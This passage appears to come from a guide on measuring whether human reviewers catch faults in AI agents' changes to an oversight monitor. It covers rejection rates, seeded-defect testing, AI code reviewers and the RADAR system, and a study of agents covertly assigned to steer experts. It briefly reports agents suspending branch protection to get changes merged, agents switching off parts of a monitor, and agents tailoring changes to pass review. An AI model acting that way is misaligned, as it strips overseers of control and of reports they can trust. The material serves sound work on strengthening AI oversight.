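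Definitions also affect comparisons over time. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full in 2017, more than the 21 it had rejected in the previous four decades or so. Part of that increase is probably due to the newer way of counting, which includes withdrawn applications.

A low refusal rate can also mean that applicants have learned what the reviewer wants. Walton points out that judges refused only 5 of 13,593 requests for wiretaps in criminal cases from 2008 to 2012. Agents may become similarly good at preparing changes that pass.

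The court makes a persuasive case that its judges put effort into review, but a high rate of modification doesn't show that they caught the errors that mattered. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report* (2021) summarizes an audit of 29 applications that the court had approved. The FBI is supposed to keep a file supporting each factual statement in an application, and the auditors found failures to follow this procedure in all 29. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors in the applications to the court and judged four of them material. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes most of the mistakes as technical and argues that none affected a decision.

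Even on that reading, the judges approved applications with errors they were poorly placed to see, because they had the government's statements but not the files behind them. A code reviewer who relies on an agent's description of its own change is in much the same position. The audit covered only approved applications, so it shows errors the court missed but not what share of all errors it caught.

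### Rates and runs for each reviewer

As with comments, the example team should break its rejection rate down by reviewer. With 80 changes each and a true rate of 5%, a reviewer would send back four on average, and anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. If the rate halved, the team would need several quarters of data to distinguish the drop from four rejections to two from chance. The team should also compare only reviewers who handle similar changes.

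Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection when one reviewer approves a long series of changes in a row. Long runs happen by chance as well. If a reviewer approves each change with probability a, the chance of at least one run of k or more approvals among n changes is

aᵏ × [1 + (n − k)(1 − a)]

as long as k is at least half of n. The run either starts with the first change or follows one of the first n − k changes, which the reviewer must have rejected. For a reviewer with a steady 95% approval rate and 80 changes, a run of 40 or more has a 39% chance. Among three such reviewers, the chance that at least one has such a run is 77%. A run of 60 or more is rarer, at 9% for one reviewer and 25% for the three.

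An alarm set at 40 would therefore go off in most quarters, even if nobody's standards had slipped. The team should use a run only as a reason to have a colleague reread a few of its changes, starting with those to permissions and approval rules. It should also sample some shorter runs, because a reviewer who knows the threshold can end a run by sending back something trivial.

Corrections made before approval help interpret the other figures. If formal rejections fall while the wider rate stays at 12.5%, reviewers have probably changed how they object. If both fall, either the agents have improved or the reviewers are looking less closely, and the team needs evidence about the approved changes to tell which. Reviewers won't always record their corrections, but the team can find them by comparing the submitted and merged versions of each change.

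### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too large a share of agents' work, but they haven't tested this. The surveillance court has long used a form of rotation. In 2013, its eleven judges took turns on duty for a week at a time, while its legal staff stayed in place. The court also kept each staff lawyer's analysis and each judge's notes, so that a judge considering a renewal could see what had worried the previous judge. A software team could keep the same kind of record for each part of its monitor.

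Rotation alone wouldn't reduce reviewers' exposure at the example team, because three people reviewing 240 changes will average 80 each however they take turns. Moving reviewers from one agent's work to another's may not help either. Yu and colleagues found that among people who reviewed several agents, approval rates rose by roughly 9 to 10 percentage points for each of the three agents with the most data, although the samples were small.

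Reviewers might benefit more from regular weeks without any agents' changes to review, but this requires more reviewers who know the monitor well.

### Why rejection quotas backfire

A manager worried about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to reject at least 10% of changes. Under the formula, the easiest way to comply is to raise f by rejecting more sound changes. Sending back a sound change over its variable names takes a minute, while finding another real fault may take an hour, and there may not be one to find.

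If the example team's reviewers catch 60% of faults, they reject 12 changes, but the quota requires 24. If they make up the difference by rejecting sound changes, the share of sound changes they reject (f) rises from 2% to about 7%, and the five faulty changes they were missing still go through. The agents resubmit the 12 extra changes, and reviewing those again at 36 minutes each takes 7.2 hours, which the reviewers could have spent looking for the five faulty ones.

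## Testing reviewers with seeded defects

The example team's reviewers may have missed almost no faulty changes or as many as 81, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell. Seeded defects avoid this problem. Someone deliberately puts a fault in a change, submits it alongside the ordinary changes, and records whether the reviewer finds the fault before approving. The share of seeded defects that reviewers find is the catch rate, which is d in the earlier formula for rejection rates.

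Review times, comments and rejections are only indirect evidence of what share of faults reviewers catch. Of these measures, only seeding measures that share directly, because the team knows how many faults it planted. The nearest alternative is to have experts reread changes that were already approved, but the experts will miss some faults too.

### Planted errors in other fields

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it, to estimate how many real errors it contained. If testers find s of the S planted errors, and also find n real ones, the estimate is

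real errors in the program = n × S / s.

Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones. They found three-quarters of the planted errors, so the program probably had about 40 real errors, of which about 10 remain. The accuracy of this estimate depends on planted and real errors being equally hard to find.

Airport screening resembles the review of oversight changes more closely, because real bombs and guns rarely turn up. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack and also measures their performance. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if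 their hit rate falls below a minimum. At the airport in the 2022 study, screeners found 88% of the projected weapons. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has described a library of tens of thousands of such images in *Covert Testing*, an official web page.

Clinical laboratories in the United States work under a similar rule. Part 493 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to process test samples alongside those of real patients or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues note this requirement in proposing seeded tests for AI companies, and they know of no published results from such tests of human reviewers there. The organizers of the laboratory tests know the correct results but the laboratories don't, so a laboratory that recognizes a test sample still has to work out the answer. A code reviewer who recognizes a seed, by contrast, already knows that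 the change contains a fault.

Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers this way. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study that invited 607 reviewers to assess three published trial reports to which researchers had added nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 for the same study, with between 418 and 522 people reviewing each paper. By either account, the reviewers missed at least two-thirds of the major errors on average, although finding errors was a large part of their task.

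### Two experiments on code reviewers

The test in which people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands used this method on permission prompts. Researchers have also tested code reviewers this way, by planting security flaws.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to review in a program that manages employees' vacations. Each person's version contained one of two faults, assigned at random. One was an SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker enter database commands in an input field. The other was a missing check that let users benefit by entering a negative number. Participants knew that the study was about code review but not about security.

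A second experiment tested whether instructions help. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line change with two faults. The program wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions, while the others were told that the researchers were interested in security problems.

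| Experiment | Instructions | Planted fault | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None on security | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| | | Missing check on a number | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| 2022 | None on security | Password in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| | | MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| 2022 | Look for security faults | Password in the log | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| | | MD5 | 25 of 41 (61%) |

A single sentence of instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found the MD5 fault. (The 2022 paper's claim that the instruction made detection eight times more likely refers to odds.) Some reviewers who missed a fault said they had been checking the code's structure and readability, and one assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment. Reviewers of oversight changes could make the same assumption about a company's security team.

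But instructions didn't help everyone. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Even then, 60 of the 146 participants did not find the vulnerability in their code.

In the 2022 experiment, adding a checklist to the security instructions made no statistically significant difference to how many people found the planted faults. Two more groups received the same instructions plus a list of either 22 general questions or 7 chosen to fit the change. Both lists had items that pointed to the faults. Of the 35 people with the longer list, 16 found the password in the log and 20 found the MD5 fault. Of the 41 with the shorter list, 19 found the password and 28 found the MD5 fault.

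These percentages aren't benchmarks for a company, because the participants were volunteers reviewing a stranger's code with nothing at stake, and only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it. The differences between groups are more informative, because the groups reviewed the same or nearly the same code. They are a reason to put a standing instruction on every oversight change, such as "Check what this would stop us from seeing." The instruction takes almost no effort to add, though its benefit may shrink once reviewers have read it a few hundred times.

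The 2021 results also show that a catch rate depends on which faults the tester plants. Reviewers with similar backgrounds, reading nearly identical code, found one fault 65% of the time and another 21% of the time. A company could truthfully report either figure as its reviewers' catch rate.

### Faulty patches sent to Linux developers

Participants in those experiments had agreed to take part, but in 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, without asking them. They wanted to know whether reviewers would accept "hypocrite commits", their name for patches (proposed changes) that contained deliberate faults. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two accounts under false names.

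In April 2021 the developers received more poor-quality patches from the same university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, took them for another experiment and asked the other developers to stop accepting the university's contributions and to review all its earlier ones again. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later concluded that the April patches had been sent in good faith. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the board also found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of Linux.

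A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board's report thanked 85 developers for the repeat review. Another pointed out that one reviewer had spent time coaching a newcomer who was really a researcher. The researchers withdrew their paper and apologized for using the developer community's effort "without its knowledge or permission", as quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota also apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project.

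The five patches took little time to review. Most of the work came afterwards, when developers no longer trusted the university's ordinary patches. Similarly, if reviewers inside a company discovered by accident that a colleague had been planting faults, they might start to suspect every change from that colleague's agents, or report the faults as an attack.

One LWN commenter argued that the affair was no worse than the fake phishing emails that employers send to see who clicks. Another replied that a senior manager approves an employer's phishing test, and that staff have usually accepted terms that allow it. That kind of consent works for code review too, because reviewers can agree in advance to be tested without knowing when.

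### How to run a test

**Authorization.** The person responsible for the oversight system should approve the test in writing, with its dates, the number of seeds and the parts of the system it may touch. The security team needs to know as well, so that a seed doesn't set off an investigation. Reviewers should hear that seeds will appear at unpredictable times and how the company will use the results. A single test lead, who doesn't review oversight changes, keeps the list of seeds where neither reviewers nor agents can read it.

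**Choosing the faults.** The best sources are the team's own past incidents and the ordinary mistakes that agents make. For an oversight system, these might include:

| Part of the system | Mistake to plant |
|---|---|
| Alert thresholds | A value that drops alerts the team still needs |
| Monitor code | A tidy-up that leaves out one type of session |
| Permissions | More access than the task requires |
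| Logs | A storage period too short for investigations |
| Approval rules | A folder left without a code owner |

The mix of seeded defects should reflect the faults the team considers likely and those it thinks would do the most harm. TSA runs covert tests in which people try to take prohibited items past screeners. In April 2019, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that one TSA office chose its test scenarios using the agency's risk assessment, while another relied largely on officials' judgment. As a result, TSA had limited assurance that the second office was testing for the most likely threats.

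The seeded defects should be plain mistakes that the tester hasn't tried to disguise. Testing whether reviewers could stop a determined saboteur is a separate exercise that needs specialists and much tighter controls. If reviewers miss plain mistakes, the team can already conclude that they couldn't be relied on to stop a saboteur.

**Matching and checking.** A seeded change should resemble the team's normal changes in size, subject and time of arrival. For the example team, that means about 150 lines, with passing tests and the usual description. Before using a seed, the test lead should have an expert from outside the team look for the fault, because a reviewer's failure to find it means little if nobody could have found it from the material available. Both experiments on code reviewers included such a check. In the 2022 experiment, two security engineers first had to find both planted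 faults, and the researchers removed any others from the code.

Reviewers shouldn't know which changes contain planted faults before they give a verdict, and whoever scores the results shouldn't know which reviewer gave which verdict. A verdict should count as a catch only if the reviewer identified the planted fault and held up the change. If the reviewer rejected the change for an unrelated reason, such as its variable names, they stopped the fault by luck, and the team should count that result separately. If the reviewer approved the change but asked for the fault to be fixed later, the verdict is a miss.

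**Blocking.** No seeded defect may take effect, even if a reviewer approves it. The team should use two independent safeguards. An automated check can block the merge of any change on the test lead's list, and the test lead can close each seeded change as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict. The automated check must not depend on settings that agents can edit. At Manji's startup, agents suspended branch protection to get changes merged, and doing that with a seeded change would put a known fault into the monitor. The team should test the block on a harmless change first and never seed defects in console settings that take effect on saving.

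**Disclosure.** The reviewer should learn the same day that the change was a test and where the fault was, whether or not they caught it. This is also the best time to ask what they looked at. Only one person without security instructions found the password in the log, and they worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. That is one person's account, but it suggests that hearing about particular faults helps people recognize them.

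**Reviewers should not be punished individually for misses.** A miss may have little to do with the reviewer. GAO's *Transportation Security* lists three possible causes of failed covert tests at airports: equipment that doesn't detect the item, officers who don't follow procedures, and the procedures themselves. Finding the cause takes deliberate effort, and an auditor told Congress in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) that TSA had no process for working out why equipment had failed in tests of checked-baggage screening. In code review, the reviewer may have lacked access to the relevant logs or had 15 other changes waiting. A manager who only reprimands the reviewer won't find the cause, and the next reviewer will have the same problem.

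Afterwards, the team has to remove the seeds from its other figures. Otherwise they will inflate its counts of changes, comments and rejections.

### Catching 18 seeds out of 30

Suppose the example team plants 30 seeds alongside the 240 real changes during its 12 weeks, and the reviewers catch 18, or 60%. Another 30 seeds of the same difficulty would probably give a somewhat different rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. If the true rate were 41%, the reviewers would catch 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 77%, they would catch 18 or fewer about as rarely.

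If the team receives a seriously faulty change about every 25 weeks, as assumed earlier, and reviewers catch 60% of them, one gets through about every 62 weeks. At the ends of the interval, it would be every 42 or 109 weeks. The team can't tell from the test which of these to expect, but it can rule out the claim that its reviewers catch nearly everything.

Supporting such a claim takes more seeds than people tend to expect, even with a perfect score. If the true catch rate were 90%, the chance of catching n seeds in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at n = 29, so a team needs 29 seeds without a miss before it can say, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90%. Each miss raises the number:

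| Misses | Seeds needed to support 90% | Seeds needed to support 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

To support a catch rate of 99%, reviewers would have to catch 299 seeded defects without a miss, which is more than the example team's output for the quarter. Five seeds, the number of patches sent to the Linux developers, can't support a rate above 55% even if reviewers catch them all.

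Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. Suppose each of the three reviewers received ten seeds and they caught 9, 5 and 4. The intervals for their catch rates, 55% to 100%, 19% to 81%, and 12% to 74%, all overlap. If the reviewers with 9 and 4 catches were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so managers shouldn't rank reviewers on ten seeds each.

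Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the team catches 12 of 30 seeds in the next quarter, the drop from 60% to 40% may look alarming, but it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the team would need nearly 100 seeds in each period. A small team will do better to combine results from several quarters than to react to each one.

The total can hide a weakness in one area. The reviewers might have caught 14 of 15 faults in alert thresholds but only 4 of 15 in permissions, which would also give 18 of 30. The team should report results by type of fault, even though the numbers are small, and use the next round to test any type that reviewers seem to miss often.

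If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. A second reviewer may help less than this because reviewers often miss the same things, as most people did with the unchecked number in the 2021 experiment. The team can measure the benefit by having two people independently review some of the same seeds.

### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who rejects every change catches every seeded defect. Any report of the catch rate therefore needs to include the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes that reviewers reject (f in the formula for rejection rates).

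Suppose an expert examines the example team's 12 rejections and concludes that 7 of the changes were faulty and 5 were sound. Almost all of the 240 changes were probably sound, so the false-alarm rate is about 2%. The team can now also use Mills's formula. Its reviewers found 18 of 30 planted faults and 7 real ones, so the real changes contained about 7 × 30 / 18, or roughly 12, faults, and the reviewers missed about 5. At the ends of the interval for the catch rate, they missed between 2 and 10, a much narrower range than the rejection rate alone allowed. (The true range is wider, because the 7 is subject to chance as well.)

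The two rates have to be read together because a reviewer can trade one against the other. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing such decisions, describes the trade. Suppose that every change arouses some degree of suspicion, that faulty changes arouse more of it on average, and that the reviewer sends back any change above a certain level. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of change, a reviewer with the example team's results would perform as follows at other levels:

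| How readily the reviewer objects | Sound changes sent back | Faulty changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| More readily | 10% | 85% |
| As in the test | 2% | 60% |
| Less readily | 0.5% | 39% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones in all three rows. A team that raises its catch rate from 60% to 85% while sending back five times as many sound changes may not be any more skilled. The trade could still be worthwhile for an oversight system, since a missed fault may do far more harm than a delay.

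### When reviewers expect a test

People may look harder when they think someone is testing them. Pistillo and colleagues cite GAO's 2019 report on airport screening on this point, and they expect seeded tests to overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work. The 2022 experiment gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Learning that the researchers cared about security raised the share who found the password in the log from 3% to 46%, and reviewers who expect seeded monitor faults have a similar hint.

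Test programs can also produce inflated scores without anyone noticing for some time. The homeland security news site HSToday summarizes a 2016 GAO report that found one TSA covert-testing program's results unreliable, with pass rates probably above screeners' true performance. TSA hired a contractor to check the results independently. GAO's 2019 report found that only one of the two TSA offices running covert tests had a process that produced good-quality results. Missing data can also inflate scores. GAO's 2016 report, *Aviation Security*, gives the percentage of airports that failed to report their results from projected images between 2009 and 2014. If airports with poor results were less likely to report, the average would be too high.

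A software company can reduce these problems by having someone whose own performance doesn't depend on the score run the test, and by accounting for every seed, including any that failed for technical reasons. To find out how often reviewers recognize seeds, the test lead can ask them, after their verdict on each seed and on some ordinary changes, whether they thought the change was a test. If reviewers caught 12 of the 13 seeds they suspected and 6 of the 17 they didn't, the 35% catch rate on unsuspected seeds is probably closer to their everyday performance. But finding a fault may itself make a reviewer suspect a test, so the true rate probably lies between 35% and the overall catch rate of 60%.

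Knowing about the tests mostly biases reviewers' catch rates upward, so a poor result is more trustworthy than a good one. If reviewers who knew about the tests still missed 40% of obvious mistakes, they probably miss at least that share at other times. A catch rate of 95% under the same conditions would be much less conclusive.

### When faults are rare

Another problem is that seeds make faults more common. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to respond. Someone who almost never encounters a fault moves toward the bottom row of the last table. They object less readily, so they catch fewer faults even though their ability hasn't changed.

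The example team's 30 seeds made up one in nine of the changes its reviewers saw, while serious faults occur naturally in perhaps one in 500. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer, so a 60% catch rate during the test could be well above the rate in an ordinary quarter. The evidence for this effect comes from people searching X-ray images, which is very different from reading code for half an hour, so its size in code review is unknown.

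Airports take advantage of this problem. They use projected weapons partly to make threats less rare and so keep detection high. If a software team seeds defects continuously at a steady rate, reviewers' heightened vigilance becomes normal, and the catch rate describes everyday conditions. If the team ends the program but keeps quoting the old catch rate, that rate no longer describes everyday conditions.

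Alternatively, a team could plant seeds so rarely that they hardly affect behavior, and wait longer for a result. At one seed for every 50 real changes, the example team would need 1,500 changes, or 75 weeks, to use 30 seeds. By then the agents, the monitor and perhaps the reviewers would have changed. For oversight changes, steady seeding at a moderate rate seems better, because it may improve review as well as measure it.

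### Whether seeds resemble real faults

Seeded defects can be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine airport screeners about what made projected weapons look fake, then had 51 others rate 600 of the images. The raters judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

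Raters found flaws or unrealistic scenarios in 65% of the images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag. Among the bag images, those with harder-to-spot weapons tended to look more realistic. This suggests that part of the 88% hit rate came from weapons that were obvious and looked artificial, though the study didn't measure how much.

A software team can run a similar check on its seeds. The test lead repairs the planted faults in ten seeded changes, mixes these with ten ordinary changes, and asks a colleague outside the reviewing team which ten came from the test. Someone who guesses will get about half right. If the colleague does much better, something other than the faults makes the seeds recognizable, and the test lead should rewrite them.

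A seed's difficulty is harder to check than its appearance. The airport showed each weapon image about 376 times a year on average, so it could calculate how often screeners missed each one. A code reviewer would recognize a repeated seed, so each seed yields only a few results. Basing seeds on faults that caused past incidents helps, because those faults got past a reviewer at least once. But a set made up only of such faults would be harder than average, since it would leave out the ones reviewers caught. Mixing in faults that reviewers sent back brings the set closer to what the team faces.

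Even then, the catch rate applies only to the kinds of mistakes the team thought to plant. A kind of mistake that nobody at the company has noticed won't be among the past incidents or the planted mistakes.

### What testing costs

Reviewing 30 seeds at 36 minutes each takes 18 hours, an eighth of the 144 hours the example team has for review. If the total stays at 144 hours, the average time per change falls from 36 minutes to 32, so the test slightly weakens the review it measures. The test lead would also need 60 hours to write, check and disclose the seeds, at two hours per seed. A team without that much time could plant ten seeds a quarter, but it would need most of a year to reach 30.

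Part of that time is also training. Riz à Porta and colleagues say feedback is important to screeners' motivation and cite research linking it to better performance.

Reviewers' trust is harder to plan for. They are more likely to accept the tests if they helped set the rules, if senior engineers also receive seeded defects, and if the company fixes the causes of missed defects, such as an overlong review queue. They will have good reason to object if the company uses the results in performance reviews after promising not to.

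Testing can also cause real incidents to go unreported. A reviewer who finds an alarming change may assume it was planted, reject it and tell nobody, when in fact an agent has tried to switch off part of the monitor. Reviewers should therefore report every serious fault as if it were real, and the test lead should be available to say within minutes whether it was planted.

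## When an AI reviewer reads the change first

The example team's reviewers caught 60% of the seeded defects on their own. At many companies, an AI reviewer now reads a change before any person does, so the person's approval partly reflects what the AI found. Together they can catch more defects than either would alone. But the person may check the AI's comments instead of the change, and then their approval adds little.

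### Three ways to divide the work

**The AI comments and a person approves.** The AI reviewer that Anthropic announced in March 2026 works this way. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, filter out false positives and rank the rest by severity. A review averages about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, so reviewing the example team's 240 changes would cost $3,600 to $6,000 a quarter. In Anthropic's use, the agents find something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines but 31% of changes under 50 lines. Many oversight changes are that small, so a person reviewing a new alert threshold will often see that the AI found nothing. How much their approval adds depends on whether they then read the change themselves.

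**The AI screens changes and a person reads only the ones it flags.** If an AI reviewer cleared 60% of the example team's changes, 96 would remain, and the reviewers could spend 90 minutes on each instead of 36. No person would read the other 144, so any fault the AI missed in them would pass review.

**The AI approves low-risk changes on its own.** Anthropic allows this in parts of its codebase, and Clinton reports that the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its changes. At Anthropic, a new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", posting comments for people to approve until they trust it. Clinton's team also tries to get malicious changes past the reviewer, which is a form of seeding, but he doesn't report what share it catches.

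A company can use different arrangements for different parts of its code.

### How Meta automates low-risk review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge changes without human review. A statistical model first scores how likely each change is to cause a production incident. An AI reviewer then reads most of the changes that score low enough. It accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, it sees no sign of risk (such as a security flaw), and every edit belongs to a category Meta considers safe (such as formatting or removing unused code).

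The rules depend on where the change came from:

| Source of the change | Main conditions for merging without human review |
|---|---|
| Fixed, rule-based edits | People have approved the rule; the AI doesn't review each edit |
| Bulk edits that an AI model generates | A low enough risk score, and AI review of each change |
| Meta's coding agent, working from a standard set of instructions | No incidents from those instructions in 60 days, few reverts or rejections, a daily limit, a risk score among the safest 20% (50% for instructions with a good record), and AI review |
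| People | A suitable role and on-call duty, a risk score among the safest 5% by default, AI review, and a stricter final check |

RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial reporting law, and anything that already requires extra review. Meta can also block particular files or sets of instructions. When RADAR approves a bot's change, it waits before merging so that a person can still object. For some human-written changes, it allows an immediate merge with human review afterwards, which would be risky for a change to a monitor.

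RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%) when Adams and colleagues wrote. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. Their median time in review was 35% lower than with human review. The paper also claims a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but no time can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

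RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so the low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews as well as people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a 13.5-fold difference before any review. A fair comparison would randomly assign changes with similar scores to RADAR or to people, which Meta didn't do.

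Adams and colleagues also report that Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without making the system less safe. But they give revert and incident rates only for the whole rollout, not separately for each threshold, so readers can't check the safety claim.

For oversight code, the larger problem is that the score predicts production incidents. Raising an alert threshold from 70 to 85 makes a monitor raise fewer alerts and is unlikely to cause an incident, so such a model could rate it as one of the safest changes. Deleting the part of a monitor that handles a rare type of session could pass as removing unused code. A company that copies RADAR should therefore exclude its oversight system from automatic approval. It should also count RADAR's thresholds and blocked files, and the rules on approval, as part of that system.

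### When both reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of seeded defects, and people working alone miss 40%, as on the example team. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the defects get past both. But the defects the AI misses may also be the ones people find hardest. If people catch only 10% of those, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% get past both.

Both outcomes are compatible with the same two catch rates. For 100 seeds:

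| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the fault | 48 | 58 |
| Only the AI finds it | 32 | 22 |
| Only the person finds it | 12 | 2 |
| Neither finds it | 8 | 18 |

In each column, the AI finds 80 faults and people find 60. A team that tests its AI and its reviewers separately, on different seeds, can't tell which column describes them.

People can also reduce the number of faults caught by dismissing correct findings. Let m be the share of faults the AI misses, c the share of those that people catch, and a the share of the AI's correct findings that people wrongly dismiss. The share of faults that gets through is

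m(1 − c) + (1 − m)a.

Dismissals are a realistic concern, since in the study of automated reviewers on GitHub, developers changed the code after at most 19.2% of valid AI comments. The table below uses the earlier assumption that the example team receives a serious fault about every 25 weeks:

| Arrangement | Faults that get through | One serious fault gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40% | 62 weeks |
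| AI alone, with the power to block | 20% | 125 weeks |
| AI, then people who catch 60% of what it missed | 8% | 312 weeks |
| AI, then people who catch 10% of what it missed | 18% | 139 weeks |
| The same, but people dismiss 5% of its correct findings | 22% | 114 weeks |

In the last row, the team would catch more faults if its reviewers couldn't overrule the AI. With these numbers, reviewers improve the result only if c is more than four times a. But an AI that blocks changes on its own would also block sound ones, and the team would need someone to identify those.

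### Measuring what people add

To measure c, the test lead runs the AI reviewer on a set of seeded changes and keeps the ones where the AI missed the fault. Human reviewers then receive those changes in the usual way, with the AI's report attached, and c is the share of faults they catch.

Estimating c takes many seeds. If the AI misses 20%, 30 seeds yield only about six misses. If people catch one of those six, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from 0.4% to 64%, which covers both the reassuring and the worrying case. If they catch 3 of 30 seeds that the AI missed, the interval runs from 2% to 27%. That would put the share of faults that both miss at roughly 15% to 20% and rule out 8%.

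Getting 30 misses takes about 150 seeds, or 300 hours of work at two hours per seed. Human reviewers need to see only the 30 seeds that the AI missed, plus some that it caught, which are used to measure wrongful dismissals. The test lead should save the AI's original report for each seed, because the AI might find a fault on a second run that it missed on the first.

It takes less work to use seeds whose faults the AI found and delete those findings from its report. This test shows whether reviewers look beyond the AI's comments, but it probably overstates c, because faults that the AI can find may also be easier for people to find. Reviewers should agree in advance that a test may include altered reports.

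c may be low because the faults are hard for everyone or because reviewers stop looking once they see a clean report. To find out which, the test lead can choose at random, for each seed the AI missed, whether reviewers see the AI's report. Suppose they catch 8 of 15 faults without the report and 2 of 15 with it. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, so the report is probably discouraging them from looking. If they catch 2 of 15 either way, hiding the report won't help, and the team needs better reviewers or a different AI.

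### Agents that were told to take a side

The randomized trial mentioned earlier measured how strongly an agent can influence an expert's decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that 86% of the time, participants chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favor.

The 50 participants were specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They used Claude Code to analyze an advisory program at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For example, they could measure output by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

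A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it also had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

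Because of the coin flip, participants would have matched the agent 50% of the time if it had no influence, which is the missing baseline for the 86% figure. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the figure ranged from 81% to 92% depending on the decision. People who already had a preference were influenced too. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them.

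Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer's sincere account of judging independently is therefore weak evidence that they did, and the same caution applies to any written notes a team requires with each approval.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favored expanding the program, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative. This effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. By then, participants had a fixed standard, because the cooperative required a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. But their earlier choices had shaped the estimate they compared with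 it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the decisions to expand or end the program, while always guessing the more common decision would have been right 61% of the time.

TecnoAndroid also objects that following a reasonable argument for a reasonable option doesn't mean giving up one's judgment. This objection is fair because no participant made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect. Working with an agent may even have helped. Mediafax reports serious errors in 3 of the 50 analyses done with an agent and in 6 of the 11 done without one, though the people who worked without one had chosen to and had less experience on average.

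### What carries over to approving code

The trial provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch faults, because neither option was wrong. It is more relevant to decisions such as whether an alert threshold should be 70 or 85. Both values may be defensible, and the right one depends on how many missed alerts the company will accept to avoid false alarms. An agent that proposes 85 will also write the case for it, and if reviewers defer as much as the analysts did, the agent in effect sets the threshold.

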